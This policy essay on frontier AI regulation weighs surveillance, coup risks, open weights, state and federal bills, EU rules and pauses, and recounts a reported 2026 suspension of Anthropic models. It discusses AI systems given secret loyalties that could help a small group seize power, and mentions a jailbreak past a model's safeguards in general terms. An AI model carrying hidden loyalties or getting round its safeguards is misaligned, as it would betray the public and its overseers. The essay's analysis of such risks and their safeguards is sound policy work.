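Whether the surveillance would be worse than the danger depends mostly on how likely it is that the weapon exists. Suppose it does exist, and better surveillance would lower the yearly chance of devastation from 55% to 8% but add a 5% yearly chance that a tyrant takes permanent control. Even someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should then accept the surveillance. But if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the weapon exists, the surveillance lowers the yearly risk of devastation by about 0.05 percentage points and still adds five points to the yearly risk of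 permanent tyranny, so it does about a hundred times more harm than good.

People also disagree about how bad permanent tyranny would be. One commenter on Tabarrok's post thought extinction would be better than a totalitarian state that never changes. Another, Wei Dai, said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism. He supported a pause in AI development partly because he thinks AI makes such regimes more likely.

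Mass surveillance is necessary only if nothing easier can be monitored. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, and making a biological weapon takes laboratory equipment. Howard suggests securing machines that print DNA, which he admits would be a big job but far less invasive than restricting every computer. Controlling such equipment is the best alternative to mass surveillance, though data centres may not remain a useful control point. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting answers from AI falls tenfold a year. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell at the same rate, a $500 million model would cost $500 after six years.

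### AI and coups

Coup leaders have usually needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They identify three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems given secret loyalties during training, and a small group with sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking and military planning.

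Their proposed safeguards include:

- Developers and governments adopt rules against using AI to help with a coup, and write them into government contracts.
- Outside experts audit models for secret loyalties.
- Companies disclose what their systems can do and how they use them internally.
- Several groups get access to powerful systems, so that none has an overwhelming advantage.
- Governments avoid putting AI development into one central project unless they need to in order to reduce other risks. If they do create one, they design it so that no small group can take it over.

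Nobody has yet used AI to stage a coup, so the argument that someone could is based on how past coups failed and on what AI may soon be able to do. This argument only partly supports critics of safety rules. A law that moved all frontier development into one government laboratory would increase the danger, but a safety law could also require companies to give auditors the access they need to check models for hidden loyalties.

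In 2026 the US government moved away from accepting contractual limits on its use of AI. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A directive of 5 June then instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict government use, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

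A company that can refuse the government is one check on the government's power, though an unelected one. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a more democratic check, in which the government would need legislators' consent for its major uses of AI.

### Open models and marginal risk

The most direct way to keep a model out of a few hands is to publish its weights, the files people need to run it. The danger is that attackers get them too. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for such releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An assessment has six parts:

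1. Identify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show how much an open model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Most of the earlier studies they reviewed did not do all this. On the evidence then available, they thought open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, but considerable risk when used to make fake intimate images. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date, because finding and exploiting them has become one of the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, so someone has to repeat the assessment as models improve.

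Kapoor and colleagues also argue that letting anyone adapt a model has political benefits, because a few companies no longer decide what it may discuss or refuse to do. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan had earlier warned that licensing would give a handful of companies influence over acceptable speech and public opinion.

The test has to include the help that defenders get. If releasing a model allows 30 more break-ins a year but helps defenders prevent 40, it reduces break-ins by 10 a year. Timing also matters because an attacker can use a flaw the day he finds it, while a company may need weeks to repair its systems. Giving defenders a model first could therefore prevent more attacks than giving it to everyone at once.

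Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large increase in risk. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5%, every step looks small, but the risk ends up 63% higher. Regulators can avoid this by also comparing each new model's risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the American government forced two frontier models off the market without using an AI safety law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

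Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

An official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain.

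At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without an individual licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited export laws covering civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

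David Sacks gave the government's reason on X the next day, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Dario Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw Fable, and that the administration had then reluctantly issued the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also worried that China might get access to the model and copy it.

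Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted largely of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that if this were generally treated as grounds for withdrawing a model, nearly all new releases would stop.

The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to selected American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

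Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* in The Straits Times. Anthropic also promised to give officials computing power for their research and early access to important new models for testing.

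### Whether the suspension reduced the danger

The marginal-risk test counts against the order. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and all eight that it names could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The eight included a small Anthropic model and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order can't restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the comparison because the other models are publicly available. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, said defenders use the same technique.

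Officials could reply that on 12 June they did not know whether a more serious jailbreak would follow. A short suspension gives them time to investigate, and a model that runs on its developer's computers can return as soon as the government is satisfied. This justifies a suspension of a few days better than one of 18 days. Officials could not have suspended the model if Anthropic had published its weights, so an open release prevents them from misusing the power to suspend a model but also from using it against a dangerous one.

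Most users could still use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, so they lost only the newer model's advantages over it. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it weakened some foreign defenders. Chatham House notes that it cut off international partners who were using Mythos to protect their systems, and that the European Union lost access days after Anthropic had offered it. Foreign AI safety institutes also lost a chance to study the models.

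To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. Anthropic already blocked some requests it knew were probably harmless, to catch more of the dangerous ones. Blocked requests go from Fable to Opus 4.8.

### Hugging Face and the defender's problem

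Two weeks after Fable returned, defenders at Hugging Face reportedly ran into restrictions of this kind. According to a column in The Wire, the company defended itself with an open model while the best guarded models sent defensive work to weaker ones. The American Conservative reports that the company turned to GLM because of Claude's restrictions, but its report covers only the analysis of the attack.

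Both accounts come from critics of Anthropic, and analysing an attack is a narrower task than stopping one. The story is plausible because Anthropic itself says that Fable's classifiers block ambiguous requests, such as searching for software flaws, even when the purpose may be defensive. But Anthropic published that description before the attack, so it doesn't show what happened at Hugging Face or whether the June classifier played any part.

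If the reports are right, strict safeguards can deprive defenders of the best tool in an emergency. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have removed the safeguards for everyone, because attackers would have gained the same tool. Quickly verifying defenders and giving them fuller access would carry less risk than keeping or removing the safeguards for everyone, if criminals could not easily pass the check. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender. After the government limited early access to one of OpenAI's models, Sam Altman said that he supported safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

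### Who could check the decision

Many critics objected more to how the government used its power to stop a dangerous model than to the power itself. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies four principles of the rule of law to the order: affected people should know the rules, they should know them before they act, officials should have clear legal authority, and the government should treat similar cases alike. The commentary notes that Anthropic, not the government, announced the order, that few people had expected it, and that lawyers doubt whether export law was meant for AI services. It adds that other companies' models with similar abilities stayed on sale.

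Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who both oppose strict AI licensing, expect unexplained orders to make companies delay new models. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* also warns that the order set a precedent for requiring a licence before release. Anthropic had described its own model as dangerous, and one cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn thought the government had just believed the company. That helps explain why officials were alarmed, but they should still have given reasons.

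Courts offered little protection against the June restrictions because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the restrictions ended through informal negotiations. As a result, no judge ruled on whether they were lawful. Anthropic had fared better in its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. According to LawAI, a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for the company in March.

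Howard compares a licensing law with a world in which people can develop AI freely, but the June case also shows that the American government could already impose a licence on one company in an afternoon. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump had earlier dropped a Biden-era requirement for companies to share safety test results, including on jailbreaks. Such a rule would have given officials less power than the export order did and might have alerted them sooner.

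This is why opponents of strict licensing joined Anthropic in asking Congress for a clear legal process. A statute could limit political power by requiring evidence, published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal, but only if officials had to use it. If Congress left the export powers untouched and added others, such as the emergency powers in the proposed FRONTIER Act, officials could still choose whichever law required the least explanation.

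## Criteria for frontier AI rules, applied to current proposals

A law's details determine whether it restrains officials or gives them more power, as well as its other costs and benefits. These eight questions cover the terms of the net benefit formula and some dangers that are hard to quantify.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How large is the harm without the rule? | Incident records, tests of current models, and a forecast of what developers would do anyway |
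| How much of that harm would the rule avert? | Faults that developers found or fixed only because of the rule |
| What new harms would it cause, and for whom? | Records of delayed products, blocked defensive work and research that moved elsewhere |
| Who can afford to comply? | Compliance costs for firms of different sizes, and counts of firms that enter and leave |
| Who gains discretion, and who checks them? | The law's standards, deadlines and appeals, and how officials have used similar powers |
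| Can the rule be reversed? | Expiry and review dates, and who would lose from repeal |
| Would a less restrictive measure do as well? | The same estimates for a weaker rule |
| Will the rule produce data showing whether it works? | Reporting duties, measurements from before the rule, and someone whose job is to publish the results |

Most of these questions come from established regulatory practice. Executive Order 12866 directs American agencies to identify the problem, compare costs with benefits and consider alternatives, including not regulating. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to study how their rules affect small businesses, and later orders call for reviews of old rules. Courts also review how agencies use their discretion.

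Discretion and reversibility matter more for frontier AI than for most products. An official who decides who may use the best AI could gain influence over research, defence and public debate, while one who licenses pesticides controls only pesticides. Reversibility matters more because nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

A rule that does badly on several questions may still be worth having if it averts a large enough harm. When nobody knows how much harm it averts, an analyst can use the break-even probability instead.

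### State disclosure and audit laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

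New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue threshold and adds independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires official approval before a developer releases a model.

The leading companies were already publishing safety plans before SB 53, so the law deserves little credit for them. It does make the plans harder to abandon, because a company that breaks its published plan can now be fined. No one knows how much danger this removes. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year, the main duties in New York had not begun, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away.

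The strongest complaint about state laws is that companies might have to follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made this argument at a debate in December. He warned that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

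CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it provides almost no evidence about the cost of three laws for the largest developers.

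Those three laws are also fairly easy to follow together. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both the New York and the California deadlines. Other states have copied the pattern. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah bill used the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but it died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

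Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Experimenting state by state works well for rules whose effects stay inside a state, but less well for catastrophic risk, because the same few companies sell the same models everywhere. If an Illinois audit finds a dangerous fault, Californians are safer too, so researchers could not measure the audit's benefit by comparing the two states. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

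State laws are fairly easy to change, which helps states correct bad rules but also makes it easier to weaken good ones. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, though not a frontier safety law, and replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed important testing requirements.

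### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered replacing the state laws with a federal one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

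The bill had not become law by December. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so she would have to introduce the new version again in the next one. The new version's full text was not yet public, so the details below come from the July version.

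The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in this table. The sums cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
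| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months |

Counting spending as well as revenue changes who bears the cost. A developer at the bottom of the large tier may earn only about $17 million a year, less than the hypothetical $20 million fixed compliance cost used earlier. But it spends at least $333 million a year on AI, and compliance would add about 6% to that. Investors who are already funding the research could probably cover the increase.

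The bill's safety standard is a test of net benefit. A very large developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

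A model can meet this standard without a safeguard that is well worth its cost. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic harm of $60 billion. It meets the standard even if a $1 billion safeguard would cut the expected harm to $10 billion. Passenger-side airbags likewise did more good than harm even though a better design was possible. A better standard would also include a test of whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

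The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill does little to guard against officials misusing AI.

### Whether assessors would be a bottleneck

Private bodies called *independent verification organisations* would assess very large developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these bodies and could revoke their licences. Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted this model, thinks competing assessors can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. It welcomed the bill because it does not write one testing method into law (Fathom, 2026).

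Competition needs several competent assessors, and they may be scarce. If there were 20 large developers, five of them very large, the bill would require 20 audits and at least ten assessors' reports a year. If each of these 30 jobs took ten specialists two months, the work would occupy 50 people full time. If only 25 suitable people existed, the assessors would have to do only half the jobs, do all of them badly, or recruit from the companies' safety teams, which would take people away from the work the law is supposed to encourage.

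The European Union had this problem with medical devices. Stricter rules took effect in 2021, but too few certification bodies had qualified to apply them. In 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028 because hospitals risked losing devices they needed.

The FRONTIER Act would be less likely to keep products from people, because a developer without an assessor's approval would face a fine but could still release its model. Every very large developer would have to hire an assessor starting a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client, even if it licenses only one. A company that could not find an assessor by then would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is more than a fifth of the average yearly revenue of a company that had only just entered the top tier. A court could impose less, but the bill contains no exemption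 for a shortage of assessors.

A shortage could also weaken the assessments. If there were only two assessors, the Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke either one's licence, since its clients would have only one other assessor to use. The bill would protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. That should encourage more organisations to do the work, but losing a licence would then be the main penalty for doing it carelessly.

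The independence requirement makes the shortage worse. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry, yet many of the people who understand frontier models have worked there. Strict rules would exclude many of these people, while lax rules would let companies choose friendly examiners. In the debate that Keith reports, Fiefia raised the conflict of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Under the bill, the developer would still choose its assessor. The government could avoid this by assigning assessors and paying them from a common fee, but this would give officials another power that someone has to supervise.

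Schruers said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company followed its published plan, as the yearly audit for large developers requires. The licensed assessors would have to judge whether the plan is good enough, which is much harder because there is no agreed way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The bill does include an early warning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many assessors there are, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are and what stops others from becoming assessors. If the government issued the first licence eight months after the bill became law, the duty to hire an assessor would begin in the twentieth month. The GAO's first report would be due by the twelfth month, giving Congress time to act before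 the duty begins.

That report would cover the market for assessors but not the companies' compliance costs or the effect on smaller developers. The Under Secretary would not publish anything on those subjects either, and would only send Congress a yearly summary of serious incidents, starting in 2028. Congress could therefore learn how much work assessors had without learning whether that work had made anyone safer.

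### Emergency orders and their review

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its development and its use inside the company. This power applies to every frontier developer, however small its revenue. An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary decides provisionally that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
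2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, must share the information behind the order, and has to show that the evidence supports it.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it.
4. A final order needs written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making new findings.
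5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could still have ended before a judge considered it. Anthropic would have had a better process within the government, because officials would have had to explain the order in writing, say what would end it and inform Congress within three days. But the Secretary could appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, so the department that issued the order would also judge the first appeal.

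The word "imminent" restrains the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this requires only that the chance be present or impending, so the disaster could be years away and many frontier models might meet the definition. A court might read the term more narrowly, but a clearer definition would be safer than relying on that.

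The bill does try to stop officials from choosing whichever law has the fewest requirements. No part of the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. A developer could sue if the government imposed such a restriction another way. But an administration could still give a different reason for a restriction. In June the Commerce Secretary cited export laws and the danger of foreign military intelligence, and lawyers would argue about whether that danger amounted to a catastrophic risk.

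There is also a gap between reports and suspension. If an assessor finds a weakness, the developer must reply in writing within 14 days, and the assessor then says whether the reply is adequate. Nothing in the assessment section directly penalises a developer that replies on time but declines to fix the problem. Fathom, which supports the proposal, wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent. This is a good criticism, because an official whose only strong tool is suspension may use it too soon or not at all. An order to repair a particular fault would disrupt users much less than a suspension.

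### Overriding state law

The July version of the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the restriction targets.

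Those laws are therefore part of the bill's baseline. An assessment of the FRONTIER Act should credit it only with what it adds, such as licensed assessors and coverage of developers below the states' revenue threshold, and not with safety plans that California already requires. Any state protection the Act removes should count against it.

The bill could remove some of that protection before replacing it. It gives no separate date for overriding state law, so the override would presumably take effect at once, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans and arrange their first audits. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own requirement even though the federal one had not begun. Courts could prevent this gap by holding that laws already in force are not "new" duties, though the sponsors' summary suggests they meant to override those laws too.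 Adding a sentence that keeps state duties in force until the federal ones start would close the gap.

An earlier draft, proposed by Obernolte and Trahan in June, had a different weakness. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI for three years. Both the bar and the federal audit duties would then have expired unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill restricts the states in fewer areas but has no expiry date.

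In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would not override state laws that protect people more. States could still respond to new dangers, but companies would get less of the uniformity they want. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective, which isn't obvious if one requires faster incident reports and the other requires stricter audits.

### The European Union's AI Act

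The European Union has gone further than the United States. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

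Most published cost estimates are for a different part of the Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus several thousand euros to verify it. A company without a quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is often critical of technology regulation, used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth.

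Researchers who had worked on the study objected that its higher figures applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. They also expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. The dispute was mostly about the baseline, and the researchers were right about that, because a company that already keeps good records doesn't face a new cost for keeping them. Neither side's estimate covers the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

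Those duties probably cost frontier developers little compared with the price of training a model. Delay is harder to measure. Companies have released some AI products later in Europe than elsewhere, but they have also blamed European privacy and competition law, so nobody can attribute the whole delay to the AI Act. The GDPR studies described earlier show that a European law can reduce the number of new products, but the GDPR covered millions of small apps, while the AI Act covers a few very large companies.

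In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponement spares companies some expense and gives officials time to finish the technical standards. It also removes 12 to 16 months of whatever protection the duties would have provided, and it penalises companies that prepared on time, which may make others slower to prepare for the next deadline.

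The postponement shows that the EU can change course, though only slowly. The Commission has to propose a change, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree to it. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

### A mandatory pause or agreed slowdown

Of the four cases, a pause could do the most good and the most harm. As of December 2026, no American law required one. The closest provision in the FRONTIER Act is the emergency order, which could halt a single developer's work.

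Someone who thinks extinction is possible would rarely reject a pause because of its cost alone. By the earlier calculation, a three-month pause that cost $100 billion in delayed benefits would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by three in 100,000. It matters more whether the pause would make AI safer at all, and the evidence on that comes mostly from models whose results depend on their assumptions about rivals, computing power and safety research.

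Who decides when a pause ends is almost as important. A government that could extend a pause indefinitely would have great power over the companies, and companies that agreed on a pause among themselves would have power over everyone else. The antitrust lawsuit over the alleged slowdown might restrain the companies, but would do so whether or not the slowdown was good for safety. A pause would be less dangerous if a law fixed its length, publicly stated the condition for ending it and required a new vote to extend it.

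Less restrictive measures might achieve part of the same aim. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Amodei wanted the law to limit such work as well as examine it. Audits alone would not slow development, but they would show whether it was speeding up as much as he fears. The findings would either strengthen the case for a limit or show that the public had avoided an unnecessary delay. But if lawmakers start with audits, development might go too fast for them to respond to the findings.

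### The four cases compared

| Question | State laws | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU duties for general-purpose models | Pause or slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the rule | Real incidents; no agreed chance of catastrophe | The same, minus what state laws prevent | The same, minus what American rules prevent | The same; also depends on how fast AI improves |
| Harm averted | No evidence yet | No evidence; not law | No evidence yet | Mostly theoretical models |
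| New harms | Paperwork; no evidence of larger harms | Mistaken suspensions; loss of state protection | Possible delays in Europe; no measurement | Delayed benefits; a lead for less careful rivals |
| Ability to comply | Main duties start at $500 million of revenue | Heaviest duties start at $5 billion; no cost estimate | Main estimates cover other duties | Leaders lose most if followers are exempt |
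| Discretion and checks | Little new power for officials | Strong powers for the Commerce Secretary; late court review | Commission decides; EU courts review | Whoever decides when it ends |
| Reversibility | Ordinary repeal, as in Colorado | Orders expire, but the law does not | Possible but slow | No evidence for a pause set by law |
| Less restrictive option | Voluntary disclosure, which companies can drop | An order to repair one fault | Disclosure without a duty to reduce risks | Testing before release; audits of self-improvement |
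| Useful data | Incident reports | Incident summaries and the GAO report; nothing on cost | Incident reports to the Commission | Only if someone measures safety progress |

The row on harm averted matters most and is the emptiest. That gap is tolerable for the state laws, which cost little and give officials almost no power, because even a small reduction in the chance of a disaster would justify them. A long pause needs much better evidence, because it could do much more damage if its supporters are wrong. The FRONTIER Act lies between them. Its reports and audits resemble the state laws, but its emergency powers could restrict a company that receives an order as much as a pause would.

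### Size thresholds

A threshold spares small firms a fixed cost, but it gives them a reason to stay small. Suppose complying with a law costs a company $20 million a year once its revenue passes $500 million, and the company keeps 15% of its revenue as profit before that cost. At $500 million it earns $75 million. Above the threshold, it needs about $133 million more revenue to earn the same profit. A company that expected to grow to $600 million would do better to stop at $500 million, sell part of itself or move some of its business elsewhere. Several tiers with increasing duties, as in the FRONTIER Act, make each jump in cost smaller.

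A threshold can also miss a dangerous developer. In June 2026, a $500 million revenue threshold would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would not cover a laboratory with wealthy investors and nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act's spending test does not solve this problem, because a developer must also meet the revenue test. A company that spent $5 billion on a model and earned $40 million would have only the basic duties. A test that required either high revenue or high spending would cover that company, but it would also cover some large firms that do little frontier work.

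Thresholds based on computing power can miss small but capable models, as SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them. This would protect small developers from the ever-expanding agency that Hanson fears, but only Congress could extend the rules to cheaper dangerous models. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction and can add a particular model that falls below it. This lets it cover more of the dangerous models and gives officials more discretion.

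A sensible compromise is to keep thresholds for routine paperwork and drop them for emergencies. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because its emergency orders apply regardless of a developer's revenue or spending. An order also covers later models trained largely on the outputs of the suspended one. But the developer must still have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a small, efficient laboratory could fall entirely outside the Act.

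### Expiry dates

If a rule has an expiry date, it ends unless someone defends it, so a bad rule is less likely to last. This is most useful when the people harmed by a rule are hard to identify. As long as renewal requires a public vote, an expiry date also guards against a pause being extended repeatedly, as Bostrom described.

The uncertainty created by a short expiry date could worsen the shortage of assessors, because few people would found an assessment company if its market might vanish in three years. A short expiry date can also end a rule before anyone knows whether it worked. If the July bill's timetable were combined with the June draft's three-year limit, and assessments began in the twentieth month, only 16 months would remain. Each very large developer might produce as few as two reports in that time. A five-year limit would allow a better test, with an independent review in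 the fourth year.

Congress would also have to decide which provisions should expire. If the federal duties expired while the ban on state laws continued, nobody would regulate the subject. The June draft avoided this by having both expire together.

### Appeals

An appeal reduces the harm from mistaken orders, but a judge may also lift a justified one. Suppose a mistaken suspension costs users $10 million a day. A review after ten days instead of 45 would save $350 million. Suppose also that lifting a justified order would cause $10 billion of harm, and that officials issue as many mistaken orders as justified ones. Early review is then worthwhile if judges wrongly lift fewer than 3.5% of the justified orders.

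That is a demanding standard for judges who have little technical training and a few days to decide. If nine orders in ten were mistaken, judges could wrongly lift up to 31.5% of the justified ones and early review would still be worthwhile. The case for a quick appeal therefore depends heavily on how often officials issue mistaken orders, and June 2026 is a single example. A judge could begin by reviewing only whether officials had given reasons and evidence, which takes less expertise than deciding whether a model is dangerous.

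### Staged duties

Staging lets lawmakers start with cheap duties and learn from them before adding expensive ones. Illinois, for example, delays its audits until 2028. Reports filed before then could show which risks auditors should examine and how many auditors the state will need.

Delaying a duty allows harm that the duty would have prevented. If audits would avert $50 million of expected harm a year and cost $20 million, each year of delay loses a net $30 million. Waiting is still worthwhile if it improves the audits enough to recover that loss, but frontier AI changes quickly, and lessons from the first reports may be out of date by the time the audits begin.

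A distant start date also gives opponents time to seek another delay, as happened with Europe's high-risk duties. Lawmakers can instead tie a duty to an event, as the FRONTIER Act does by waiting until the first assessor is licensed. Companies then don't have to use a licensed assessor before one exists, but an official can postpone the duty by not issuing a licence. Setting a latest start date would prevent that, and a waiver would protect any company that had tried and failed to find an assessor.
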